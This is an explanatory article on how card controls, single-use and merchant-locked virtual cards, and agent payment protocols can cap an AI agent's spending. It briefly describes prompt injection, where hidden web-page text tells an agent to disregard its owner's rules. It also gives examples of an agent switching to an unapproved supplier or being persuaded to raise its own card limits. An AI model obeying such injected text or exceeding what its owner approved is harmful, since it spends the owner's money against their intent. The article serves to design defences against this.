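# Merchant category codes and restricted virtual cards as spending limits for AI agents

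## How a card payment works and where a limit can be set

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Some tasks involve buying something, such as a flight or a software subscription, so the agent needs a way to pay. In 2026 several financial technology companies began to offer payment cards for agents. The owner can set rules, called card controls, that restrict a card to certain kinds of merchant, a single seller, an amount or a number of purchases. The bank or card program behind the card declines any purchase that breaks these rules.

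Companies first used card controls to limit spending by people. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Payment Systems*, a 2021 handbook for US bank examiners, describes one-time card numbers that employers give to staff and can restrict by amount and type of merchant. It also describes debit cards that pay only for permitted goods, such as the medical items that a flexible spending account covers. These controls matter more with an agent, because an employee usually has some sense of what the employer would object to, while an agent may misread an instruction or choose a poor substitute for an out-of-stock item. If nobody reviews the order, the card control is the last check before the payment goes through.

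How much a control can catch depends on when it acts and what information the card program has at that moment. The easiest way to understand both is to follow a single purchase.

### One purchase of $50

Suppose a small company asks its agent to order coffee and milk for the office. The agent picks an online supermarket, fills a basket worth $50 and enters a card number at checkout.

The company is the cardholder and the supermarket is the merchant. The issuer is the bank or card program that provides the card and approves or declines each purchase. The acquirer is the bank or processor that signed up the supermarket to accept cards. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the issuer and acquirer and writes the rules that both follow. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) calls this a four-party system, not counting the network.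 American Express and Discover run three-party systems, in which the network also acts as issuer and acquirer.

This scheme has no separate role for the agent. When the agent types a card number into an ordinary checkout page, the supermarket receives only the card number. The issuer knows that an agent holds the card only if the company set it up as an agent's card.

Authorization comes first and takes seconds. The supermarket's payment software collects the card details and passes them to the acquirer, which sends a request over the network to the issuer. The issuer checks the account for available funds and signs of fraud, then sends its answer back along the same route. If it approves the payment, it reserves $50 but transfers no money yet, and the supermarket can pack the order.

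The request itself is short. Zmuda, in *Seeing like a network*, prints a sample from Increase, a company whose software lets other businesses issue cards. For the supermarket order the same fields might look like this:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and currency | 50.00 USD | The sum that the merchant asks the issuer to approve |
| Merchant category code (MCC) | 5411 | A four-digit number, which the acquirer assigns, for the merchant's main line of business; 5411 stands for grocery stores and supermarkets |
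| Merchant identifier | 1234567890 | A number for this merchant's account with its acquirer |
| Merchant descriptor | CORNER GROCER ONLINE | The short merchant name that also appears on the cardholder's statement |

The basic request doesn't list the items bought, such as coffee and milk. The category code describes the shop, which may also sell wine, gift cards and televisions. Some transactions do carry itemized data, but Zmuda calls support for it inconsistent.

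According to Zmuda, the card industry devised category codes in the 1970s to set fees, because a jewelry store carries a higher risk of fraud than a bakery and so pays a different rate. Networks still use the codes for pricing. The Congressional Research Service lists the merchant's code among the factors that determine the interchange fee, the part of the merchant's costs that goes to the issuer. Spending limits therefore rely on codes that acquirers assign for other reasons and sometimes assign incorrectly.

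In clearing, the next step, the supermarket submits the final amount, and the acquirer and network pass it on to the issuer. Increase's *Visa*, a guide for developers, describes authorization as synchronous, meaning that the merchant waits for the reply, and clearing as a confirmation that arrives later. The order can change between the two steps. If the milk has run out, for example, the final charge might be $46. Network rules also permit a final charge above the approved amount in some cases.

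In settlement, the issuer sends the money to the acquirer, generally in a batch with many other payments. Clearing and settlement together take one to three business days, according to the Congressional Research Service. The acquirer often credits the merchant sooner, in effect lending it the money. The merchant pays a total fee of about 1 to 3 percent, so the supermarket keeps between $48.50 and $49.50. The company sees a $50 charge on its statement next to the merchant descriptor.

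Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025) requires merchant data to stay the same or consistent for the life of a transaction, so that a purchase can be traced through these stages. Visa's *Standards Reminders for Merchant Name Descriptor Field* requires the merchant to spell its name the same way on the receipt and in the authorization request, clearing record and any dispute. The merchant may not vary the name to hide from compliance programs. A control that matches on a seller's name relies on merchants and acquirers following these rules.

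### Where a limit can act

The company can set the first limit before the card exists. The number that the agent typed probably belonged to a virtual card, which is a card number without a plastic card and works online over the same networks as any other card. Some virtual cards are single-use, which fits the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's description of virtual card numbers as changing with every use. Others keep their number for months and draw on a recurring budget. In either case, somebody decides beforehand what the card is for, and can limit the amount, the period, the merchant categories and sometimes the seller.

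*Issuing for agents*, developer documentation from the payments company Stripe, gives the example of an agent that books travel. The agent's card allows only the airline and hotel categories, so a restaurant's request fails. A second example caps spending at $1,000 a month and $100 per purchase. Such limits can be tightened or loosened later as the task changes.

At authorization, the issuer applies these stored rules to the request. It can also ask the company's own server for a decision while the merchant waits. Stripe waits two seconds for a reply by default, then falls back on the card's stored rules. Increase allows about four seconds, according to Zmuda. A live check can use more information than a stored rule because the company can attach notes to the card when issuing it. In one of Stripe's samples, the notes contain an order number and the expected supplier's name, which the company's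 server can compare with the merchant in the request. The server can also check the amount against the order's budget, or count the agent's purchase attempts in the past few minutes to enforce a velocity limit, which caps the number or value of purchases in a period.

A limit is most effective at authorization, because a decline stops the purchase before the merchant hands anything over. This is also where it is hardest to match what the company knows with the information the merchant sends. For example, the company may know that the agent is trying to buy coffee, but the authorization request shows only a $50 charge from a supermarket.

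A control can act again at clearing, when the final amount arrives. The supermarket may well have shipped the order by then, so a check at clearing is mainly useful against a wrong charge and much less useful against a wrong purchase. Mastercard (2026) announced on July 23 that it was enhancing the clearing controls on its virtual card platform, with Citi the first bank to launch the new features.

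After that the company can dispute the charge. In a chargeback, the cardholder complains to the issuer, the issuer investigates, and if it finds against the merchant it takes the money back through the acquirer. In Stripe's example, a $75 approval turns into a $92 charge, and software compares the two figures and files a dispute over the $17 difference. The deadline for filing is 110 days after clearing.

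An agent's own mistake is harder to undo with a chargeback. Suppose it orders $50 of whisky instead of coffee, and the supermarket delivers the whisky and charges the right price. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency lists processing errors, duplicate billing, identity theft, price discrepancies and missing refunds among the reasons for a chargeback, and the whisky fits none of them. *Agent cards*, a help page from the bank-like startup Mercury, compares an agent's purchases to those of an employee with a corporate card, for which the company is responsible. Customers keep their normal dispute rights, and the fraud process covers card details stolen by an outsider, but Mercury doesn't count the customer's own agent as an outsider. The company could try to return the whisky. It could also freeze the card, but that would only stop later purchases. Most of the protection against an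 agent buying the wrong thing therefore has to come from the rules applied when the card is issued and when a payment is authorized.

### Cards for agents in 2026

When Mercury launched its agent cards in August 2026, its chief executive, Immad Akhund, said that customers had already been manually giving ordinary virtual cards to agents, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reported. By November, Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate all offered agent cards, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026). Stripe provides tools for other businesses to build their own. The products differ most in how much the agent may decide about its own card.

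Mercury gives the agent the least control over its cards. Only a person can create an agent card, raise its limit or unfreeze it, and only in Mercury's app. The agent can fetch the card number, expiry date and security code through a software interface and then spend up to a daily, weekly or monthly limit. Mercury says this caps the worst case, because an agent that goes wrong can spend only what is on the cards a person gave it. When setting up an agent card, a person chooses debit or credit, a nickname and a limit on total spending, but does not choose merchants. Restrictions by merchant name or category code are part of the broader budgets that Mercury introduced in the same launch.

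Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, creates a new card number for each purchase by an agent. According to Ramp's *Agent Cards*, the number works at one merchant, up to the amount requested, and expires after the first authorization or after 12 hours, whichever comes first. Each number draws on a "fund", a pot of money with a spending policy set by the customer. Ramp also bars agents from 13 merchant categories, including gambling, dating services, securities brokers, cigar stores and pharmacies, according to its *Limits & restrictions*.

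In principle, this is the most restrictive of the designs, but the agent picks the fund, finds the seller and requests the amount. If it chooses the wrong seller, the card is locked to the wrong seller. The company's intentions are reflected in the fund's rules and in a step in Ramp's *Payments* guide, where the agent confirms the merchant, total and funding source before it buys. The guide also covers x402, a payment method still in early access that draws on a separate wallet. Ramp warns that card and fund controls do not necessarily apply to it.

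Corpay, a business payments company, gives agents more control. Its Agent Card, launched in July 2026, lets approved agents create virtual cards themselves, according to *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* (Bacudo, 2026). Corpay says these agents are "within the same controls" as its existing payments, in an announcement excerpted in Glenbrook's *Corpay Introduces Agent Card Capability to Power Secure Agentic Commerce*. Stripe lets a company either set the limits itself or, if its account has the necessary access, ask an agent to create the card.

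Finance chiefs seem to want people to keep control of budgets. In survey figures that PYMNTS published, 52 percent of chief financial officers would let autonomous AI recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, while fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) reports that 57 percent of surveyed finance chiefs require two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. A company that gives an agent a card may have to rely on rules written in advance instead of a second approver.

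They may be a poor substitute for that person. In an example from the same PYMNTS article, a company approves the renewal of a contract with a named supplier, and its agent finds a cheaper quote from a different seller. The new price is well within the card's limit, but nobody approved that seller. If the payment goes through, it is an over-permission, meaning a purchase that the card allows but the buyer did not want. The opposite error is a false block, in which the card declines something the buyer wanted. Ramp's ban on pharmacies would cause one if a company sent its agent to buy a first-aid kit from a pharmacy's website.

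The card companies' pages set out the rules but give no figures for how often a card approves a purchase its owner didn't want or declines one the owner did want. Whether the owner can rely on the card depends on how often both errors happen.

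## Which parts of a spending instruction a card limit can express

Both errors occur when the purchases the card permits differ from the purchases the buyer intends. An over-permission is a purchase that the card permits but the buyer doesn't intend, and a false block is a purchase that the buyer intends but the card doesn't permit. If the two sets of purchases were the same, the agent could buy only what the buyer wanted, even if it chose badly.

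P can use only the fields that an issuer can test. The authorization request supplies the merchant's category, identifier and country, along with the amount and date of the purchase. The issuer also keeps a running total of the card's spending and a count of its purchases. Each card control tests one or more of these fields at every purchase, and the issuer approves the purchase only if it passes every test.

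An issuer therefore can't tell two purchases apart if their fields match. Suppose a shop sells a black ink cartridge and a color one at $32 each. The card has to allow both or neither, and either choice is an error if the buyer wants only the black one. Stricter settings don't solve this, because adding a test can only make P smaller, which may remove some over-permissions but may also create false blocks.

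The two sets don't show how often either error happens. A card whose only rule is a $40 cap permits a huge number of unwanted purchases, but these do no harm unless the agent tries to make them. The set I is less precise than the notation suggests, because buyers leave things out of their instructions and sometimes realize what they wanted only after receiving the wrong item.

### Category lists, caps and velocity limits

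A category rule can be an allow-list or a block-list. In Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, an allow-list declines every category that the company didn't name, while a block-list approves every category that it didn't name. With merchants that nobody anticipated, an allow-list therefore risks a false block and a block-list risks an over-permission. Visa's rule codes for business cards include both kinds, with ready-made blocks for groups such as office-supply, electronics and jewelry merchants.

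A Stripe spending cap for a category limits only that category, whereas an allow-list blocks every category not on it. If a company caps office supplies at $40 and sets no other controls, the card still works at a jeweler. Stripe's default cap of $500 a day covers only cards without a spending limit of their own, so on a plain reading the jeweler could charge up to Stripe's separate ceiling of $10,000 per authorization.

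A per-transaction cap limits the cost of one mistake, but the agent can repeat the mistake. *Spend Controls for AI Agents* (Arvanaghi, 2026), a post for the financial technology company Meow, describes an agent that misreads an instruction and places the same order forty times. The post also proposes a card with caps of $500 per purchase and $2,000 per month. If each order cost $50, that card could approve all forty, for a total of $2,000. A velocity limit on the number of purchases would stop the loop sooner. Highnote, a card-issuing company, also offers cooldown rules that force a wait of a minute or an hour between purchases.

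How much a periodic cap allows depends on when each period starts. Under a $2,000 cap per calendar month, an agent could spend $2,000 on January 31 and another $2,000 on February 1. A window that looks back a full month from each purchase would decline the February payment. Lithic's *Spend Limits*, which documents an older feature of a card-issuing platform, describes a "monthly" limit that looks back about 25 days. Under that limit, an agent could spend $2,000 on March 1 and again on March 27. It could spend about $30,000 over a year, compared with $24,000 under calendar months.

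Vendors don't agree on the vocabulary either. Adyen's *Use transaction rules* calls a period "rolling" if it restarts on a schedule, such as every Monday, and "sliding" if it is counted back from the current payment. Stripe's guide to cards for agents mentions a rolling period, but Stripe's page on spending controls says date-based intervals start at midnight UTC. That is 7 p.m. in New York in winter, so an agent there could use up a daily budget at 6:55 p.m. and start on the next one ten minutes later.

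Refunds can cause false blocks. In Lithic's example, a card with a $1,000 monthly limit makes a $900 purchase on day 1 and receives a full refund on day 5. On day 10 the card declines another $900 purchase, because the refund doesn't restore the limit. Adyen restores the refunded amount to the limit, but the original purchase still counts toward any limit on the number of purchases. If an agent returns a wrong item, either rule could block it from buying the right one.

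The company also has to choose which cards share a cap. Lithic's *Velocity Limit Rules* distinguishes a limit of $500 a day on each card from the same limit on the whole account. If ten agents each hold a card, the card-level limit allows $5,000 a day in total and the account-level limit allows $500. A monthly cap on a single-use card can't limit total spending for the month, because the card closes after one purchase. The monthly budget has to be set at a higher level, as it is in Ramp's funds. Stripe can apply one cap to all of a cardholder's cards together, and it carries a card's spending limits over to its replacements.

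Running totals can lag behind an agent's purchases. Stripe warns that a purchase can take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total, and Lithic says spending may exceed a velocity limit in edge cases. A person rarely makes several purchases in half a minute, but a group of agents sharing one budget easily could. A per-transaction cap avoids the problem because it needs no record of earlier purchases.

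### Buying an ink cartridge

Suppose a buyer tells an agent to "buy a black ink cartridge for my printer, under $40 delivered, returnable, no subscription" and gives it a single-use card capped at $39.99. The card allows only category codes 5943 (office-supply stores) and 5732 (electronics stores). The table shows how the card would treat seven purchases, and what would change if the buyer also allowed general marketplaces. The purchases and prices are illustrative.

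| Purchase | Price delivered | Wanted? | Office and electronics stores only | General marketplaces added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cartridge, office-supply store | $32 | Yes | Approved | Approved |
| Right cartridge, general marketplace | $29 | Yes | Declined: false block | Approved |
| Cartridge for another printer, office-supply store | $32 | No | Approved: over-permission | Approved: over-permission |
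| Gift card, office-supply store | $25 | No | Approved: over-permission | Approved: over-permission |
| Trial of an ink plan, electronics store | $5 | No | Approved: over-permission | Approved: over-permission |
| Phone case, general marketplace | $18 | No | Declined | Approved: over-permission |
| Right cartridge, office-supply store | $46 | No | Declined | Declined |

Allowing marketplaces removes the false block, but it also lets the agent buy anything they sell for under $40. The buyer can't use categories to allow the $29 cartridge and block the phone case, because both come from the same merchant.

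Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* lists gift cards among the purchases that category rules prevent. Such a rule should block a merchant whose main business is gift cards. But category codes, in Zmuda's words, "classify the entity, not the basket", so a rule that lets an agent buy ink at an office-supply store also lets it buy gift cards there.

The ink plan is harder to handle because it costs $5 today and renews at, say, $12 a month. If the single-use card closes as intended, it will block the renewal charge, but the agent can still sign up, and the seller may still claim that the buyer owes the money.

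A company could start with its own records to replace the illustrative counts with real ones. Adyen's *Create and manage rules* describes a way to test a new rule on past transactions. If someone first marked which of those purchases the company had wanted, the test would give a rough estimate of how often the rule blocks wanted purchases and how often it allows unwanted ones. The estimate would not cover purchases that nobody had tried before, and an agent may well try different purchases from an employee.

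Some parts of the buyer's instruction fit the card's fields much better than others:

| Part of the instruction | Closest card field | What the field leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "a" cartridge | Number of purchases | How many items are in the basket |
| "black ink cartridge" | Merchant category | The product and its color |
| "for my printer" | None | The printer model and which cartridges fit it |
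| "under $40" | Amount | Little, if the store makes one charge |
| "delivered" | Amount | Any separate delivery fee or import duty |
| "returnable" | None | The seller's return terms |
| "no subscription" | Number of purchases | The agreement to pay later |

The price is the only part of the instruction that the card expresses well. Choosing the rules more cleverly wouldn't help much, because none of the 48 on Visa's list refers to a product, return terms or a ban on subscriptions. They cover merchants, places, currencies, amounts, dates, business hours and cash withdrawals.

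Newer agent payment systems can express some of what a card limit can't, mostly outside the payment itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate, which covers paying for it. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines constraints on the payee, amount, total budget, recurrence, date, payment method and payment provider, plus a link to the checkout record. Apart from that link, these constraints are much the same as those on a business card.

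Checkout is a better place than the card to check return terms. A sample record from an earlier version of AP2 contains a plain-English request for red shoes, a field for product codes and a field that requires the purchase to be refundable. According to its *Schema Reference*, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online shopping lets a merchant attach return and refund policies to the items in a cart. An agent or another program could use those policies to check that an item is returnable before paying.

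A specification may include a field for the product without enforcing it. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced Verifiable Intent, a specification that Mastercard developed with Google to record what a buyer authorized. According to its documentation, software checks the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase. The buyer can also tie a list of allowed items to the record. But product name, brand, color and size are only informational, so specifying "black" would not block the purchase of a color cartridge.

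Bank transfers may eventually include a little more information about what a payment is for. Zmuda points out that ISO 20022, a newer format for payment messages, has a code for the payment's purpose, such as energy or salary. Such a code would still be far too broad to specify a cartridge for a particular printer.

### What issuers and critics disagree about

The issuers' best argument applies even when P isn't close to I. Arvanaghi argues that a spending limit in a prompt is only an instruction, which a confused or manipulated model may ignore. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides text on a web page that tells the agent to disregard its owner's rules. The issuer's cap still applies because the attack changes only the model's behavior. Arvanaghi's $2,000 card works only at software and cloud merchants, and Arvanaghi concludes that a compromised agent could spend at most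 $2,000 on it in a month.

Checking that bound on loss means finding the most expensive series of purchases the card would approve, which depends only on P. The issuer can therefore guarantee the bound without knowing what the buyer wants. A prompt can't provide a similar guarantee, which is probably the best reason to give an agent a restricted card instead of an ordinary one.

A monthly card limit can let through more than its stated amount, depending on how the issuer counts a month and how many cards the agent can get. Network rules also let some charges settle above the approved amount. The limit holds only if the agent can't raise it. *Velocity controls*, by the card-issuing bank Cross River, describes limits that cardholders set for themselves, mainly for budgeting. An agent with access to those settings could be persuaded to change them, and then only a limit higher up, such as one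 on the account, would still hold. A card limit doesn't cap what the agent agrees to pay later, so an agent that pays $99 for the first month of an annual contract may have committed the company to $1,188.

Issuers also argue that business payments already have the controls agents need. In PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026), Ryan Taylor of the payments company WEX points to programmable controls like those on virtual cards. PYMNTS's *Virtual Cards Have a Head Start on the Future of B2B Payments* (2026) likens virtual cards to "a permission layer for corporate money".

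This argument is strongest when the company has already decided what to buy. Suppose it owes a supplier $700 on an invoice. With Visa's rules, it can restrict a card to that supplier's merchant identifier, an amount of exactly $700 and a single authorization within a range of dates. P then contains little besides the intended payment, so the card expresses most of the buyer's intent. The ink cartridge purchase is harder to express because the buyer has let the agent choose the seller, product and price.

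Critics point to purchases that meet every card limit and still go beyond what the company approved. PYMNTS describes one example, a switch to a cheaper, unapproved supplier. For illustration, suppose the approved renewal costs $6,000, the card allows up to $6,500 at software merchants, and the other supplier charges $5,200. The purchase would go through and the company would pay $800 less, but it may have chosen the original supplier after a security review or because moving its data would be expensive.

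The issuers' guarantee on losses doesn't address the objection, which is about expressing intent. Spending stayed $1,300 below the cap. Arvanaghi recommends that a person approve larger or out-of-category purchases, but a cheaper quote in the same category is less likely to trigger that step. It may also get less scrutiny elsewhere, because PYMNTS reports that 61 percent of firms in one study reserved real-time identity verification signals for high-value or high-risk payments.

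Parts of the card industry accept the critics' point. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, writes that when a buyer delegates to an agent, intent becomes "less visible at the moment of transaction". EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, has proposed adding a layer of data about what the consumer allowed the agent to do. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, conventional payment authorization "was not designed to provide" this layer.

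A card locked to the approved supplier could have stopped the agent from switching suppliers. Visa's rules can restrict a card to named merchant identifiers, and Stripe is testing a similar control with selected customers. The agent could still renew on the wrong plan, or for three years instead of one, if the price was below the cap. A lock on the seller and the amount doesn't control which of the seller's products the agent buys, although Ramp says that its agent cards let a company define "exactly what gets purchased". To catch the wrong plan, a person has to check the order, or software has to compare each item with a list of what the agent may buy.

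## Product records on single-use and merchant-locked card numbers

Around 2000, banks began offering card numbers that closed after one purchase or worked at only one seller, to keep thieves from reusing stolen numbers. Several banks later stopped offering them to consumers. Ramp's agent cards and their competitors rely on the same two limits, so the older products give some idea of where an agent's card is likely to fail.

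### The first disposable numbers

Much of the early technology came from Dublin. Flitcroft and O'Donnell proposed giving cardholders extra card numbers with limits on their use in *Credit card system and method*, and first applied for a patent in March 1998. O'Donnell later ran Orbiscom, which sold the system to banks. Allied Irish Banks launched it in August 2000, American Banker reported, and within two months 10 percent of the bank's active online customers with credit cards had downloaded the software.

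American Express announced Private Payments that September, and MBNA, a large US card issuer, followed with ShopSafe a few weeks later. Sapsford (2000), in *Security fix*, described the American Express number as free to cardholders and good for one transaction. American Banker's *Amex Plays Hide 'N Seek Online* reported that at least two overseas companies had launched similar technology months before American Express announced its product, which it called a breakthrough. Discover dates its system to January 2000.

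Customers of American Express and MBNA downloaded a small program, clicked an icon when they were ready to pay, and typed a password to get a number. MBNA's ShopSafe also let customers choose between a single-use number and an ongoing number for one merchant, with a spending limit for that site, according to *MBNA Offers Single-Use Credit Card Numbers*. By the end of 2000, a consumer could already restrict a number to a single use, one merchant or a set amount, which are three of the main limits on today's agent cards. Citigroup also bought Orbiscom's system, and Citi's virtual numbers let customers set a dollar limit or an expiry date, according to DansDeals' *Citi Kills Virtual Card Numbers On AA Cards*.

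These systems required the buyer to contact the bank before each purchase. Rubin and Wright (2002), in *Off-line generation of limited-use credit card numbers*, proposed a way around this, in which the number carries its own limits:

1. The buyer picks the limits on a personal device, which encodes them as a short string.
2. The device turns the real account number into an encryption key, using a hash function (a calculation that is easy to run but impractical to reverse).
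3. It encrypts the string with this key. The result has 16 digits and looks like a card number.
4. The merchant sends the result to the issuer along with the buyer's name and billing address.
5. The issuer uses those details to find the account, computes the same key, decrypts the limits and checks the purchase against them.

The first four digits of a 16-digit card number usually identify the bank, and the last is a check digit. That leaves 11 digits for the limits, or 100 billion possible values. In Rubin and Wright's example, the limits are $100, one week, two uses at the same store, and books only. Without itemized data, the issuer could probably enforce the books-only limit only by checking that the merchant was a bookseller.

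If an agent used the scheme, the owner would also have to create each card number and keep the real account number from the agent, because anyone who knows the account number can create card numbers with any limits.

The Israeli company Cyota developed another disposable-number system, SecureClick, under the guidance of Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. American Express Israel planned to offer it to all its cardholders from March 2001, according to Globes' *American Express Israel to enable secure Internet shopping using Cyota product* (2001).

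### Why several companies withdrew them

Few cardholders used the numbers. According to Digital Transactions' *Discover Redoubles Its Commitment to Single-Use Card Numbers*, Orbiscom said in 2004 that an average of 10 percent of accounts used them, almost double the share a year earlier. American Express had closed Private Payments earlier that year. First Data, a payment processor, had promised to offer Orbiscom's product to its client banks but never launched it, blaming a lack of interest.

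Banks also had an alternative with better incentives in 3D Secure, which Visa and Mastercard were promoting. Online shoppers using it enter a secret code in a pop-up window. Merchants that adopted it could pass some chargeback costs to the issuer, and Visa took 5 basis points off interchange, or 2.5 cents on a $50 order. Merchants didn't have to do anything to accept single-use numbers, but they got no discount for accepting them.

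Discover offered disposable numbers for longer. In 2011 it announced that it would stop creating them, saying that other security measures had made them unnecessary, and told Time that fewer people were using them than it had expected. Julie Conroy McNelley, an analyst quoted in American Banker's *As Visa Pushes One Form of Disposable Data, Discover Ditches Another*, called the numbers "clunky" and said that cardholders had little reason to use them when banks already promised zero liability for fraud. Discover kept the service going after all, but closed it in 2014. Cardholders could create numbers until February 6, and *Discover Nixing Alternate Credit Card Number Program* gives March 15 as the last day that existing ones would work.

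Bank of America, which had acquired ShopSafe along with MBNA, ended it on September 20, 2019. In a notice reproduced in Doctor of Credit's *Bank of America Discontinues ‘ShopSafe’ Virtual Credit Card Numbers* (2019), the bank pointed to its fraud tools and to digital wallets, which also hide the card number from the merchant. Customers had to replace any ShopSafe numbers they had saved with merchants or linked to recurring bills.

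Neither Discover nor Bank of America said that the limits had failed. This is weak evidence that the limits worked, since a card company has little to gain from publicizing purchases it wrongly declined. Still, the reasons these companies gave mostly concern human shoppers' convenience and security. An agent doesn't tire of requesting a new number for every purchase. And since fraud protection generally doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, its owner has more reason to want a limit.

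Businesses already had a reason to limit how cards are used, because they hand them to employees. Mastercard bought Orbiscom in 2009 for $100 million and used its technology in inControl, which lets a company limit spending by merchant category, amount and day of the week. Michael Fiore of Mastercard told American Banker that "the explosion of use" had come from payments between businesses. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, called the overall adoption of one-time numbers "not a failure, but a big disappointment". Bank of America offers companies single-use numbers for paying suppliers.

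Privacy, a consumer service, offers single-use, merchant-locked and category-locked cards, and now recommends them for agents in its marketing. Ferraro (2025), in *AI Agent Payment Solutions in 2026, Compared*, suggests locking a card to an AI company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, so that an agent can pay for computing but can't shop elsewhere.

### From the substitute number to the real account

A substitute card number has to look ordinary to the merchant and still let the issuer find the right account. With Private Payments and ShopSafe, the merchant sent the temporary number through the usual channels, and the issuer's servers matched it to the customer's real account.

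Flitcroft and O'Donnell suggested keeping two lists of card numbers for each customer, one with preferably five to ten active numbers and the other with reserve numbers. When the customer uses a number, the issuer cancels it and activates the next one in reserve. They also described an alternative that encrypts the digits of the real card number into another number with a valid check digit.

However, "use" can mean different things. Ramp's number expires after the first authorization, while Privacy closes a single-use card after the first purchase. Stripe says the virtual card from Link, its digital wallet, can't be used twice. The card also has an expiry time, which is 12 hours after the request in Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*.

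Suppose a merchant sends a $1 trial authorization to check that a card is real, then a second request for the $50 order. If the issuer closes the card at the first authorization, it declines the order even though the agent did nothing wrong. If it waits until the payment clears, the order goes through, but the agent could make a second, unwanted purchase before then. The issuer could keep the card open after small trial requests, but it would need a way to tell them from real $1 purchases.

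A seller lock raises a similar question about what counts as the same seller. An issuer can recognize a seller in at least three ways:

- **Merchant identifier.** The issuer compares the number for the merchant's account with a stored one. A retailer may have several accounts, perhaps for different regions or for its website and its app, so a lock on one identifier can block a purchase from the right company.
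- **Merchant descriptor.** The issuer or the card's owner compares names. In a sample request from Stripe, the merchant's name is "Acme Supplies", while the note attached to the card reads "supplier_acme". An exact comparison would fail, so the owner's server needs a list of which names belong together. A loose comparison might accept an unrelated company with a similar name.
- **First use.** The card locks to the first merchant that charges it, as Privacy's cards do according to *Is There a Bank of America Virtual Credit Card?* (2023). The owner doesn't need to know the seller's details in advance.

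A first-use lock works well against theft from a seller's database, which was the original worry, because the real purchase has already locked the card to that seller by the time a thief steals the number. The lock does much less to control an agent that picks the seller, as the agent does with Ramp's cards. An owner who wants to choose the seller has to enter it beforehand, which brings back the problem of sellers having multiple identifiers and names.

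The next table compares the two kinds of card in some hypothetical events. In these examples, the single-use card closes at the first approved authorization. The merchant-locked card has a total cap of $50 and locks to the first merchant identifier it is used with.

| Event | Single-use card | Merchant-locked card |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trial authorization, then a $50 order | Declines the order | Approves the order only if the trial doesn't count toward the cap |
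| One order sent in two parcels, with authorizations for $30 and $20 | Declines the second parcel | Approves both |
| Same seller, second order through another identifier | Declines | Declines |
| Agent buys from the wrong shop first | Approves, then closes | Approves, then locks to the wrong shop |
| $12 subscription renewal after a $5 trial | Declines | Approves |
| Refund after the purchase | Arrives only if the issuer kept the link to the real account | Arrives normally |

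Single-use and merchant-locked cards fail in different situations. Allowing a second charge lets a merchant bill separately for an order sent in two parcels, but it also lets a subscription renew. Orbiscom encountered this problem early and let customers allow a limited number of reuses for subscriptions. Bank of America's ShopSafe numbers lasted up to a year and could be used for monthly bills.

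In 2000, the year Private Payments and ShopSafe launched, American Banker reported that disposable numbers didn't work for subscriptions, shops that stored a card for one-click buying, car rentals that required the card more than once, or bookings more than a month ahead. American Express advised its customers on when not to use one. An agent would need the same advice, since booking travel is a standard example of a use for an agent card. Late and larger charges cause further complications, which depend on network rules.

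To handle refunds, an issuer must keep a record of a card number after closing it. Link's payment records include the amount and status of any refund, so Stripe evidently keeps track of a purchase after the agent has used the card. If an issuer deleted its record of which buyer the number belonged to, a merchant could send a refund to the number without the money reaching the buyer.

As with the ink plan, closing a card doesn't end the contract. In *'Virtual Card' Offers Online Security Blanket*, a 2005 post to a cryptography mailing list, John describes using merchant-specific numbers to leave subscriptions that were hard to cancel. When John sent a cancellation notice and turned off the number, the companies always sent a warning that the card no longer worked before they processed the cancellation, though this is only one customer's experience.

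### Credentials that carry more detail

Newer payment credentials attach a description of the purchase to the payment. With Link, an agent files a spend request that must include an amount and at least 100 characters of context on what it is buying and why. For a virtual card, the request must also include the seller's name and web address. The agent can add line items with a product name, quantity, price and product code. The customer sees all this on an approval screen and has 30 minutes to respond. If the customer approves, the agent gets a single-use credential.

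In Stripe's example, an agent buys running shoes for $120 plus $11 shipping, so it asks for $131. Some shops show shipping or tax only after the buyer enters card details. If the agent had asked for only $120, it would have to raise the request and get a second approval before using the card, and Stripe doesn't guarantee that the increase will work.

Link enforces the amount the customer approved, so the agent has to start a new request if a charge exceeds it. The line items affect only what the customer sees. Stripe doesn't describe any check of those items against the shop's basket, so an agent that misreads a product page could describe a black ink cartridge, get approval, and buy a color one at the same price. The customer's approval can still catch a mistake that shows up in the description, such as the wrong printer model or an unfamiliar seller.

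For a virtual card, the agent supplies the seller's name and address itself. Stripe's list of problems that an agent may have to resolve includes a charge above the approved amount, but not a charge from a different seller. A Shared Payment Token is a substitute for card details that Stripe limits to a particular seller. For these tokens, Link identifies the seller instead of relying on the agent's description. That makes the token a stronger seller lock than a name typed by the agent, but it works only with sellers that accept such tokens.

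Visa and Mastercard have their own agent tokens, which replace the card number with one that the network recognizes as an agent's. Mastercard requires agents to register and pass verification first, according to Ferraro. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that Visa embedded its payment network in ChatGPT in June 2026, with spending limits, approval steps and approved merchants as safeguards. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave the example of a customer who asks for wireless headphones under $150. The reported safeguards would check the price of that purchase but not the product.

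Forestell said Visa was changing its tokens and the data it captures to deal with cases where the customer and merchant both acted properly but "something happened in the middle". Better records could help settle a dispute about the wrong headphones, but they wouldn't necessarily stop the purchase.

Signed mandates, such as those in Google's AP2, describe a purchase in the most detail. A signature can show whether the record has changed since the buyer or agent signed it, but a program still has to compare the record with the order. The table shows which details each system checks and which it mainly displays or stores.

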